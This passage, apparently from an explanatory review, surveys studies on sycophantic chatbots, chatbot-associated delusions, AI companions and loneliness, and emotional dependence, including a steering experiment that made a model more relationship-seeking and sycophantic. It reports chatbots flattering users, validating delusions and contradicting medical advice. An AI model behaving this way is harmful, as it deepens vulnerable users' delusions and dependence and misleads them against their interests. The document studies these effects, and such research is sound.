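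Experiments so far only weakly support these arguments about what could happen. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that brief conversations with an agreeing chatbot made people more likely to rate themselves above average in traits such as intelligence and empathy. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for the same effect in a trial with 1,364 Americans. Most participants had twelve conversations over three weeks about possibly unwise things they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Compared with participants who talked to a neutral chatbot, those who talked to an agreeing one did not end up rating themselves higher relative to the average person, and their intellectual humility was the same. They rated themselves slightly higher relative to specific people in their lives, but the difference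 could be due to chance.

Users of the agreeing chatbot changed their view of other people a little more than their view of themselves. By the end, they were less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with others. In a separate experiment, people who had just talked to the agreeing chatbot expected that it would take more effort for a friend, partner or relative to understand them. Both effects are small, but they suggest that an agreeing chatbot may affect how people rate the company of others sooner than how they rate themselves.

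### When the belief is a delusion

Since 2025, newspapers and psychiatrists have described people who came to believe, during long exchanges with a chatbot, that they had a divine mission or special powers. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) lists three common themes: a spiritual awakening or hidden truth, a chatbot that is conscious or godlike, and a mutual romance with the chatbot. The popular name, "AI psychosis", is not a recognised diagnosis, and some psychiatrists prefer "AI-associated delusions" because most of the patients have delusions without the other symptoms of psychosis.

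*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) describes the proposed mechanism as a feedback loop. A user mentions a strange idea, the chatbot validates it, the user becomes more convinced and says something stranger, and the cycle repeats. The idea of a grand destiny is also, in a sense, an extreme form of esteem, because a patient and articulate companion tells a person who feels overlooked that he matters more than anybody knew.

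The best series of cases comes from Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*. They searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at an American hospital system between December 2022 and April 2026, and found 28 (0.013%) whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. The chatbot had apparently amplified existing symptoms in 18 of them and had become the subject of the delusion in six. It seemed to have set off symptoms in only three previously healthy people. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, so people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness.

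This is probably an undercount, since a record mentions a chatbot only if somebody asked and wrote down the answer. Bergson and colleagues say their figure agrees with an OpenAI estimate from October 2025, that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. But the two figures measure different things, since OpenAI's covers everyone who shows these signs, whatever the cause. It would mean 70,000 people a week for every 100 million users, many of whom would have been ill without ChatGPT.

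In individual cases, it is hard to tell whether a chatbot caused a person's delusions. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who came to hospital with grandiose delusions and hallucinations. Over three months she had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, which had told her that someone she liked felt the same way and had suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a fever and a racing heart and had not slept at all for a week, and doctors investigated her extensively for physical illness. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) attributes a patient's mania to drugs. In excerpts from his chats, the chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice.

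*Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) gathers 35 reported cases, but only timing links the chatbot to the illness in them. Mania makes people sleep less and talk more, so it could cause the long chats as well as result from them. Television and radio have also appeared in people's delusions without necessarily causing them. In the hospital records, 24 of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy, but far more people were using chatbots by then.

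Researchers can't ethically assign people at risk of psychosis to a chatbot that agrees with their delusions. They could instead use dated chat logs to track how patients' symptoms changed alongside their chatbot use, and compare these patients with similar ones who used chatbots differently. Current evidence makes it plausible that validation worsens some people's delusions, but gives much less reason to think that it often makes healthy people psychotic.

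### What validation is good for

Contradicting a delusion often doesn't work either, as *The Dynamics of Delusion* points out. Ordinary shame can be similar. A man who has told nobody about his debts, and expects contempt if he does, may need to hear that other people have been in the same position before he can think about what to do. A chatbot's agreement might give someone who hears only criticism at home a more accurate opinion of herself. Earlier research discussed in *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) credits companions with emotional support, validation and help with self-development.

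Therapists routinely validate people. Dialectical behaviour therapy, which the psychologist Marsha Linehan developed for people who were often suicidal, combines validation with work on changing behaviour. The therapist treats a feeling as understandable in the circumstances without endorsing what the client did because of it. A therapist could tell the woman that her hurt made sense and that she may still owe her sister a call.

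ELEPHANT's measure of validation doesn't make this distinction. A reply that says "it's understandable that you feel upset" counts as validating even if it then says the user behaved badly. Both research teams acknowledge that the rates of around 90% in the table therefore include a good deal of ordinary tact. Siding with both parties is harder to defend, because it concerns the verdict rather than the tone.

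### Chatbots that disagree

The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues also included a chatbot that questioned people's views and pointed out flaws in their reasoning. Compared with users of the agreeing chatbot, its users felt less certain of their views, felt less understood, found the conversations less helpful and felt worse after them. Users of the neutral chatbot felt no less certain of their views than users of the agreeing one. But after three weeks, users of the agreeing chatbot did not have better emotional wellbeing than users of the one that challenged them.

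When another 500 people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, 54.6% wanted to continue with the agreeing one. They mostly said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to say its advice was objective. By contrast, people in Rathje and colleagues' experiments considered disagreeable chatbots highly biased and agreeing ones unbiased. People may see disagreement as fair if they have asked for it and as biased otherwise.

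In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated a chatbot lower for respect and satisfaction when it was set to be objective than when it was on its normal setting or either of two flattering ones. The odds that a conversation would lower someone's confidence were about five times as high on the objective setting as on the normal one. The respect ratings may measure only how respectful the chatbot sounded, since an honest objection can be respectful in Ikäheimo's sense without feeling respectful.

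People can also ignore a chatbot's correction. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices solving technical problems, one participant had a mistaken theory about what was wrong with a model. A less agreeable chatbot corrected the theory directly, but the participant ignored the correction, left the problem unfixed and later rated the chatbot as unreliable because of the correction. As a group, however, participants felt they had improved more with this chatbot than with a sycophantic one, and found the work more engaging.

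In the first of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, warm criticism made people as willing to repair a relationship as machine-like criticism did. Warmth also narrowed the gap between how much people trusted the integrity of critical replies and of endorsing ones. Participants only imagined the conflict and read a single reply, so the experiment doesn't show whether people who talk to a companion every night would tolerate one that sometimes told them to make amends.

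## Do AI companions make people less lonely or more?

Talking to an AI companion usually makes people feel less lonely for a while, but in trials lasting two to four weeks the benefit mostly disappears. In the largest of these trials, people asked to have a personal conversation with a chatbot every day ended up lonelier than people who carried on as usual. Studies lasting a year link heavier use to slightly worse outcomes, but they can't show which causes which.

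These findings conflict less than they appear to. In short experiments, researchers ask how lonely people feel straight after a conversation, while in longer ones they ask about people's lives in general. A woman can feel less lonely just after closing the app and still say at the end of the month that she has nobody to turn to. Researchers have also compared chatbots with different things, including a stranger, a word game, a diary and nothing at all.

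### Fifteen minutes to a week

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues ran the best-known experiments, reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024; published in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in 2026). In April 2023 they had people recruited online spend fifteen minutes in one of five ways, and asked them before and afterwards how lonely they felt.

| How people spent the 15 minutes | Number of people | Loneliness before (0 to 100) | Loneliness after |
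|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Chatting with a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with a chatbot they took for a human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |

Talking to the chatbot lowered loneliness by about seven points, and so did talking to another participant. Watching YouTube made little difference, and people left alone with their thoughts became lonelier. But the other participant was a stranger who had signed up for the same paid task. The groups were also small, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference between the stranger and the chatbot.

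The drop in loneliness was largest among people who thought the chatbot was human, which fits the evidence that people feel less heard when they know a reply comes from AI. But the comparison is weak, because only 37% of the people told the chatbot was a person believed it, and the researchers left out the rest. Those who believed it may simply have been enjoying the conversation more.

To find out why the chatbot helped, De Freitas and colleagues gave 1,381 people one of three versions. A warm companion called Jessie lowered loneliness by 8.7 points. A formal assistant that offered no emotional responses lowered it by 2.1, and a chatbot that could only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion did not lower it at all. People rated Jessie 71 out of 100 for making them feel heard, the assistant 25 and the limited chatbot 12. Statistically, feeling heard explained more than twice as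 much of Jessie's advantage as the chatbot's perceived competence did. But the team measured feeling heard and loneliness at the same time, so people who already felt less lonely may have rated Jessie higher for listening.

Asking people about loneliness before a chat might also prompt them to report an improvement afterwards, so in a further experiment with 713 people, the researchers asked only after the chat. People who talked to Jessie scored 25.6 for loneliness, and those who used the limited chatbot scored 36.9.

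The longest experiment lasted a week. One group talked to Jessie for fifteen minutes a day, and another only answered the questions about loneliness. Among the 314 people who completed all seven chats, loneliness fell by an average of about six points per session, from 36.6 to 30.7. After the chat, they were clearly less lonely than the other group on four of the seven days.

The relief does not seem to have built up over the week. Loneliness fell by about six points in each session but by only about one point a day, so most of each drop must have worn off before the next session. The people who only answered questions also became less lonely, and the gap between the groups did not grow. The researchers suggest that people may have found even a daily question about their feelings caring. More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23% against 14%), but the results were similar when the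 researchers included the dropouts.

These experiments show that a chatbot can comfort people in the short term. Participants tended to expect less relief than they got, so some people who would benefit may never try one. But most participants were not very lonely to begin with, as starting loneliness scores were around 36 out of 100.

### Two to four weeks

Li's *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* describes a trial with 296 students in their first semester of university. For two weeks, some texted a randomly chosen first-year student every day, some texted a chatbot called Sam, and some wrote a one-sentence diary entry. The researchers had designed Sam to be an ideal friend who listened, validated feelings and checked in. The two texting groups chatted a similar amount, about eight to ten messages a day according to Gizmodo.

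UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that only the students who texted another student were less lonely at the end. Sam did no better than the diary. Students felt less negative after talking to Sam than after writing in the diary, so the chatbot again gave short-term comfort. But Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did, which suggests that sympathetic replies are not enough to reduce loneliness over time.

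Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a commercial AI companion, or playing the *New York Times* word games. Participants sent screenshots as proof and did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week, and 155 finished the study. By the end, the groups did not differ reliably in loneliness or in social health, a measure that includes satisfaction with friendships and a sense of belonging.

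This trial was too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction. With about 78 people in each group, it was likely to detect only a difference of roughly 0.45 standard deviations or more, whereas loneliness fell by 0.2 to 0.3 after a single chat with De Freitas and colleagues' companion. The trial does give some reassurance about habit, because among people who answered a survey four weeks after it ended, 62% of the word-game players had carried on playing but only 22% of the Replika group had carried on chatting.

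The largest trial, a French one, had the worst results. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of the adults in their sample to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The AI group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, puts the number of participants at 12,365. She adds that people in the AI group rated their conversations as pleasant, so asking themselves whether they enjoyed the chats would probably not have alerted them to any harm.

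A trial this large can detect very small effects. In their *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026), Fréget and colleagues calculated that 8,000 completed surveys would be enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. If answers on a ten-point scale typically fall two points from the average, that is about an eighth of a point. So a result can be statistically significant even if the average participant would hardly notice the change.

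Compliance is harder to judge because the researchers never saw the conversations and participants kept their own count of the days they chatted. The main analysis compares everyone by assigned group, whether or not they followed the instruction. This keeps the comparison fair, but including people who ignored the instruction dilutes the effect, so it may have been larger for those who chatted every day. The plan allowed for a fifth of participants to drop out and included a check on how far unequal dropout could change the results.

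A bigger difficulty is that the AI group began both using a chatbot and spending time each day on their feelings and concerns. The control group had no matching task, although according to the trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), they did record any days when they talked to AI about personal matters. Writing about their worries in a notebook for a month might also make some people feel worse. The trial therefore shows what happens when people take up daily personal conversations with AI, but not how much of the harm comes from the AI.

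The French result is compatible with the smaller trials. Li's trial compared Sam with another daily task and had about 100 students in each group, too few to detect a difference of the size that Fréget and colleagues planned for. The month-long British trial by Kirk and colleagues and a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI also found no clear effect on psychological and social health.

### A year

No study has randomly assigned people to use an AI companion for a year, so researchers have followed people who chose whether to use one. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for twelve months. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported more emotional isolation, which was measured with a single question. Chatbot use did not predict a significant decline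 on a broader, more stable measure of social connection, but people who felt less connected later used chatbots more.

The evidence for each direction of influence therefore depends on the measure of loneliness. The better measure supports the plausible idea that lonely people turn to chatbots. The evidence that chatbots then make them lonelier comes from the single-question measure. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution, which seems right, since a pattern that appears on only one of two measures may be due to chance.

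Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 people who used Character.AI. About a year later they reached 439 of them again, 108 of whom had stopped using chatbots. The researchers measured general wellbeing, which includes loneliness along with belonging, support and satisfaction with life.

Among people with the same initial wellbeing and the same chatbot use a year later, those who had used chatbots more intensively at the start did not have lower wellbeing at the second survey. However, people who started as heavy users tended to remain so, and heavy users at the second survey had lower wellbeing and spent less time with other people in person. Zhang and colleagues conclude that lost human contact mostly explains the link between chatbot use and low wellbeing.

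The estimated effect is very small. At the second survey, people whose use was one standard deviation more intensive spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others. People who spent one standard deviation more time with others had about 0.14 standard deviations higher wellbeing. Multiplying the two figures gives the estimated effect on wellbeing of spending less time with others, a decrease of about 0.02 standard deviations for each standard deviation of more intensive use.

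Another problem is that the researchers asked about time spent with others only in the second survey, alongside chatbot use and wellbeing. A man whose marriage ended in the spring might see fewer people, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more, all because of the breakup. His answers could look the same if talking to a chatbot had reduced the time he spent with friends. Also, although most of those who didn't return had left the recruitment site, the people who did return had been less happy and had used chatbots less intensively than those who didn't. Zhang and colleagues corrected for such differences, but they couldn't correct for ones they hadn't measured.

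### Does the chatbot take time away from people?

Researchers offer three main explanations for why chatbots might comfort people for an evening but fail to help, or do harm, over longer periods. The most familiar is displacement, in which time with a chatbot replaces time with people.

In the best test so far, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least fifteen minutes a day and paid them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Software blocked more than thirty of these services in their browsers. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The two-week group also saw people in person more often and felt better supported, while working about as many hours as before. Two weeks after the trial, they were still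 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group.

Productivity, not companionship, was the most frequent use for 84% of these participants, and only about 3% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that without AI they had asked their family for recipes or tried out ideas on colleagues. So an assistant may reduce human contact just by answering questions people used to ask each other. The person who would have been asked also loses a sign of being valued, such as a call from a niece who likes her aunt's cooking and wants a recipe.

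The effects were modest, and participants knew what they had given up, which could have influenced their answers. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26% compared with 14%). Only about 8% of responses from the two-week group mentioned turning to people for something the participant would otherwise have got from AI, and 42% described little or no change in their social lives. Giving up AI did not improve people's mood or general wellbeing. Still, the researchers chose at random who went without AI, so this is much stronger evidence for displacement than a survey would be.

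The time spent chatting can't fully explain the French results, because Fréget and colleagues asked for only one brief conversation a day, which is too short to replace a dinner with others. If the chats led people to eat alone more often, they must have made people less inclined to seek company. Yutong Zhang's description of AI companionship as a "social snack", quoted in SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026), suggests that the chat eases loneliness enough that the person no longer bothers to ring anyone.

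Guingrich and Graziano's results don't fit this idea well. After one week and again after two, people in the Replika group said they wanted company, support and someone to talk to more than the word-game players did, though the difference had disappeared by the third week. For those two weeks, using Replika seemed to increase people's desire for company rather than satisfy it. But wanting company doesn't mean they arranged any, and the trial found no reliable change in their social health.

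Researchers could separate these possibilities by repeating Zhao and colleagues' trial with people who use companion apps every day. They could record daily how much time participants spent with others, how much they wanted company and how lonely they felt, to see which changed first.

### Does it keep people dwelling on their problems?

Another explanation is rumination, which means going over the same troubles without getting closer to solving them. A chatbot will keep discussing someone's quarrel with their sister after a friend would have changed the subject. Fréget told Osmonbekov that an AI conversation may sometimes "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination", and leave someone less inclined to go out or call somebody.

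Fréget and colleagues had described this possibility in their plan before the trial. They predicted that rumination would increase loneliness and depression, and that chatbots that took the user's side in a conflict could make people less likely to repair the relationship. The results match the first prediction. They also fit the finding by Ibrahim and colleagues that three weeks with an agreeing chatbot left people slightly less satisfied with their social lives. But people could also have felt worse because they were seeing less of their friends, so the match doesn't show that rumination was the cause.

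A better test would vary what people talk about. Researchers could ask one group to discuss their problems with a chatbot every day, another to discuss films or cooking with it, and a third to write about their problems in a diary for the same length of time. If rumination is the cause, both groups who focused on their problems should do worse than the group who discussed films or cooking. If only the group who discussed their problems with the chatbot did worse, the chatbot's replies would be the likely cause. Li's trial included a diary, but participants wrote only one sentence a day, which left little room to ruminate.

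Zhao and colleagues' participants became less lonely without AI, but rumination is unlikely to explain this because they had hardly used AI to talk about themselves. Chatbots may affect loneliness through more than one process, depending on how people use them.

### Does it matter that nobody needs anything back?

Li's explanation is that people need to give support as well as receive it. In the UBC press release, Li said a chatbot can offer people plenty, but they "never have the chance to give something back". Students in the trial were more likely to respond in kind to a person's warmth than to Sam's. Li thinks that this exchange of support makes people feel they matter, and that AI companions may lack it.

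This would explain why people can feel heard and still be lonely. Being useful to somebody may give people good evidence that they matter. A student who helps a nervous classmate through her first exam can see that she made a difference. She may also earn gratitude, which Ikäheimo considers a form of esteem. Sam could thank her for her kindness too, but she couldn't help Sam in the same way because Sam had no exam to take.

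One older study counts against the idea that giving is essential. De Freitas and colleagues describe a four-week programme in which trained callers rang people two to five times a week for about ten minutes. The calls reduced loneliness, although the callers were there to give support rather than receive it. The people they rang may still have given something back, such as a joke or a question about the caller's day. But if mostly one-way attention from a human helps, then Sam may have lacked attention from someone with a mind, as the philosophers who doubt that chatbots can recognise anyone would expect.

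Another, more ordinary explanation is that a student who texts a classmate for two weeks gains an acquaintance, whom she might sit next to in a lecture or meet for coffee. Loneliness depends on whether people have the relationships they want, and she now has one more. The students who texted each other were also the most likely to continue after the trial.

Researchers could test these explanations by pairing people with human partners who follow different rules. Some partners would only listen and encourage, while others would also talk about their own troubles and ask for advice. Everyone would be anonymous and live far apart, so nobody could make a friend on campus. If giving support reduces loneliness, people whose partners asked for advice should end up less lonely than people whose partners only listened. If both groups improved equally, and more than a group using a chatbot, having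 a human partner would be enough to produce the extra benefit. Programming a chatbot to ask for help would be a poorer test, because users would have to believe that the chatbot needed help.

### Who might still benefit

An average effect close to zero can mean that a chatbot changed nobody, or that it helped some people and harmed about as many. The trials so far can't distinguish these possibilities well. Guingrich and Graziano looked separately at 31 Replika users with signs of vulnerability, such as loneliness, low self-esteem and mental health problems. These users did not report a bigger effect on their social lives than the other 47, but groups this small would reveal only a large difference. The French trial is big enough to detect smaller differences, and its plan includes comparisons by age, relationship status and initial loneliness.

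Evidence about people with little human support is thin and mostly second-hand. SmarterArticles describes a survey led by Yutong Zhang in which the companion users who confided most in their chatbots had the lowest wellbeing, especially if they had few people to talk to. They may have confided in chatbots because they were already unhappy. *Do AI companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), an article on a wellbeing app's website, describes a study that surveyed 1,200 Chinese college students three times. Students who felt supported by chatbots tended to become less lonely, but also more anxious about meeting people, and that anxiety was associated with more loneliness. Moen reports that the benefit appeared only in students who already had strong support from other people.

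However, not everyone who turns to AI for comfort is isolated. Crédoc, a French research institute, found that people who use AI for emotional purposes have busier social lives than average but still feel lonely. Advice to socialise more would be of little use to them, as they may lack recognition rather than company.

Companions seem most likely to help isolated older adults, but these trials included few of them. Dunn, the senior author of Li's study, says in the UBC press release that students have many chances to meet people, and that chatbots might be valuable to people who don't. Osmonbekov reports that loneliness fell in a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot. We would need to know how similar people fared without the chatbot before crediting it, because loneliness also fell among participants in De Freitas and colleagues' study who only answered questions.

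Whether a companion is worth having depends on what it would replace. The claim that a chatbot is as good as a person is based on a comparison with fifteen minutes talking to a stranger doing paid work online. Claims that it is worse than a person, or that it makes people lonelier, are based on comparisons with two weeks of texting a classmate and with carrying on as usual, respectively. None of these trials compared a chatbot with an old friend. Li's comparison with a classmate is the right one for a student who has many classmates nearby. To learn whether a chatbot would help a widower who cannot leave his flat and may go days without speaking to anyone, researchers would need to assign people like him to a chatbot, a regular call from a volunteer or a waiting list, and follow them for months.

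## When does turning to a chatbot become emotional dependence?

A widower who cannot leave his flat might come to rely on a chatbot much as he would on a volunteer who rang every afternoon. He would look forward to the conversations and be upset if they stopped. Most people feel this way about somebody, so these feelings alone don't show that he is dependent in a worrying sense.

Heavy use alone doesn't amount to emotional dependence. A programmer may use a chatbot nine hours a day and never think of it on holiday. Attachment is a bond with something a person turns to for comfort and would be sorry to lose. Researchers who study emotional dependence look for distress when the chatbot is unavailable, and for people wanting it more while enjoying it less. Distress is the weaker sign, because people also grieve for things they were fond of but didn't depend on.

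Two studies from 2026 define the problem by how people use a chatbot, not how much. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts relying on a chatbot for comfort as overreliance when it is compulsive, shuts out other people or weakens a person's ability to decide for herself. It treats harm separately, since someone may rely on a chatbot too much without being harmed. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) studies use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with the rest of her life. By either definition, the woman who quarrelled with her sister could tell a chatbot about her day every evening without having a problem, but she would have one if she kept opening the app when she meant to stop.

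### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish between liking something (getting pleasure from it) and wanting it (feeling an urge to seek it out or carry on). The two usually go together. People return to a café, for example, because they enjoy it. But people can also keep wanting something they no longer like, as when someone is still scrolling at one in the morning through a feed that stopped being interesting at midnight.

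Kirk and colleagues designed their British trial to see whether this happens with chatbots. They recruited 2,028 adults to talk to one for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later. In both studies, the researchers randomly varied how relationship-seeking each person's chatbot was, meaning how much it showed personality, simulated feeling and tried to build a bond. They also randomly varied whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

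Every participant talked to the same model, Llama-3.1-70B, with one adjustment. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained an extra list, called a steering vector, on pairs of replies in which one reply sought a relationship and the other avoided it. Adding the vector to the model's own numbers makes the first kind of reply more likely, and subtracting it makes the second kind more likely:

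steered state = normal state + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ (lambda) works like the dose of a drug, and the trial used values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The researchers steered the model instead of instructing it to be friendly because a participant could have told an instructed chatbot to stop. In simulated conversations, requests to stop hardly changed how a strongly steered model behaved.

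After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation the gap was only 4 points, because ratings had fallen for the relationship-seeking chatbots and risen for the others. People found the two kinds about equally helpful.

To measure wanting, the researchers asked people every Friday how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. Users of relationship-seeking chatbots were 6 points sadder on average. Sadness rose by about 2 points a week across all the chatbots, and faster with the warmer ones. As sadness rose, people's sense that the chatbot understood them fell by 1.7 points a week. That sense was 10 points higher with relationship-seeking chatbots, but it also fell faster with them. Kirk and colleagues point out that excitement fades in good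 human relationships too, while the attachment deepens.

At the end of the month, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down and that they could either say goodbye to their chatbot or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took time and earned nothing extra, but 44% chose to do it. The odds were twice as high as among people who had only one session, so politeness probably doesn't explain all of it. This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies. Users of relationship-seeking chatbots also ended the month 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A single session had no clear effect on this a month later.

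Averages can hide individual changes in opposite directions, so Kirk and colleagues also worked out whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month.

| | Wanted the chatbot more | Wanted it less |
|---|---|---|
| Liked it more | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liked it less | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less showed what the researchers call signals of dependency formation. The researchers estimate that this pattern occurred in roughly 25% of people who used relationship-seeking chatbots and 21% of those who used relationship-avoiding ones, or one extra case for every 23 people who used the relationship-seeking kind. The difference was larger when they compared people who discussed personal matters with a relationship-seeking chatbot to people who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding one, with one extra case for every 11 people in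 the first group.

The 23% includes anyone whose liking fell and wanting rose, however slightly, so it doesn't estimate how many people became addicted. Wanting was also measured by a single question about sadness. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose the chatbot, which might make anyone sadder. The comparison between chatbots is more reliable because everyone faced that loss.

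Talking to a relationship-seeking chatbot for four weeks did not improve people's emotional or social health compared with talking to a relationship-avoiding one. The relationship-seeking chatbots put people in a slightly better mood after each conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. People who talked about personal matters ended with marginally worse emotional health than those who debated politics.

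### The dose that people like best

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, attachment was strongest at the moderate dose of 0.5, whereas dependence on most addictive drugs increases with the dose. People's ratings of how engaging the chatbot was, their tendency to see it as a friend and their wish for AI companionship in future also peaked at 0.5. At a dose of 1, people liked the chatbot less and became less attached to it, perhaps because they found so much simulated emotion off-putting. The trial tested only five doses, so the true peak could be some way above or below 0.5.

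The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. Scores rose by about one point a year, and the median 2025 model matched a dose of 0.28. That is closer to the peak than to zero, and if the trend has continued, this year's models may have reached or passed the peak.

A company that adjusted its chatbot's warmth until people found it most engaging would therefore also make them most attached, whether or not it meant to. If it tested the chatbot only in first conversations, it would overestimate how much people would enjoy the warmth a month later.

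It isn't clear which part of the warmth produces the attachment. Steering made the model more sycophantic as well as friendlier. Its scores on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at a steering dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, so people may have become attached partly because the chatbot agreed with them. Memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most of the results. But even among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking one were more likely to think it remembered them.

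### Does spending more time make people dependent?

The four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI measured dependence more directly. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. To measure dependence, they asked participants about needing the chatbot and feeling distress when separated from it.

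In a month-long study by Fang and colleagues, people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and saw less of other people. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, with individual averages from one minute to 28, but the researchers did not assign these times. Someone who is becoming dependent will probably talk for longer, so dependence may have caused the heavy use. A bad month at work could also have caused both. To learn whether heavy use makes people dependent, researchers would have to assign some people to five minutes a day and others to half an hour.

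The trial randomised voice and topic, and both had small effects. Among people who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time, those who used either of its two voices were slightly less dependent than those who typed, though this advantage faded with longer daily use. This comparison is not fully random, because people with the expressive voice talked for about six minutes a day and those who typed did so for about four. Adjusting for time can therefore bring back differences between people that random assignment had removed.

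Personal topics were associated with slightly less dependence than freely chosen ones. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, by contrast, personal conversations increased reliance by almost 9 points out of 100 compared with debates about politics. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the comparisons were different and Kirk and colleagues used a milder measure of reliance. It was based on whether people wanted to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and whether they had used its advice.

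Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, report another result from the MIT and OpenAI trial. Participants said before and after the month-long trial whether they would prefer to discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those assigned to personal topics, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%, while neither changed much among those assigned to impersonal topics. Because topics were randomly assigned, this is better evidence of an effect than the link between dependence and time.

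Shi and colleagues argue that many people never set out to confide in an AI. Someone asks for help with a tense email to a colleague, complains about the colleague, gets a kind answer and comes back the next time she is upset. This seems plausible, but coming to prefer an AI isn't the same as depending on it. Someone who just found the conversations useful would report the same preference, and the researchers' question about preference didn't measure whom people turned to afterwards.

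### How common is dependence?

Most published figures count people who use AI for comfort, whether or not they depend on it. Nguyen and colleagues cite recent American surveys in which 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Among teenagers, 12% used them for emotional support or advice. Shi and colleagues cite platform reports that about 3% of interactions with ChatGPT and Claude involve emotional support. These figures would include both someone who once asked how to comfort a bereaved friend and someone who cannot sleep without talking to a chatbot.

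Suh and colleagues came closer to measuring dependence. In August 2025, they surveyed 114 American adults who had taken part in a five-week experiment on AI use the year before. In that experiment, people assigned to use AI for social and emotional purposes became more attached to it but no more dependent. The survey asked people to rate their agreement with ten statements about problematic use from 1 to 5, and the average was 1.62. Seven people (6.1%) averaged above the midpoint, and none averaged as high as "somewhat agree".

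The true rate could be higher. Participants who did not return for the survey had been more impulsive and more likely to report a mental health condition than those who did. The researchers also left out statements about two of the clearest signs of dependence, feeling anxious without the chatbot and failing to cut down on using it, because another questionnaire in the survey covered similar topics.

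What people used AI for seemed to matter more than how often they used it. Those who said in 2024 that they used AI for company reported more problematic use a year later. Using AI to manage feelings and difficulties statistically accounted for 77% of this link, and frequency of use for 22%. The result supports the distinction between heavy use and dependence, but some of the link comes from overlap in the questions, because the scale for problematic use includes turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety. The survey also asked about emotional use and problematic use at the same time.

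Nguyen and colleagues analysed 114 chat histories that 110 adults had donated from Replika and Character.AI, after leaving out those that were only role play. At least one of 14 behaviours linked to overreliance appeared in 63% of the histories, and signs of harm appeared in 10.5%.

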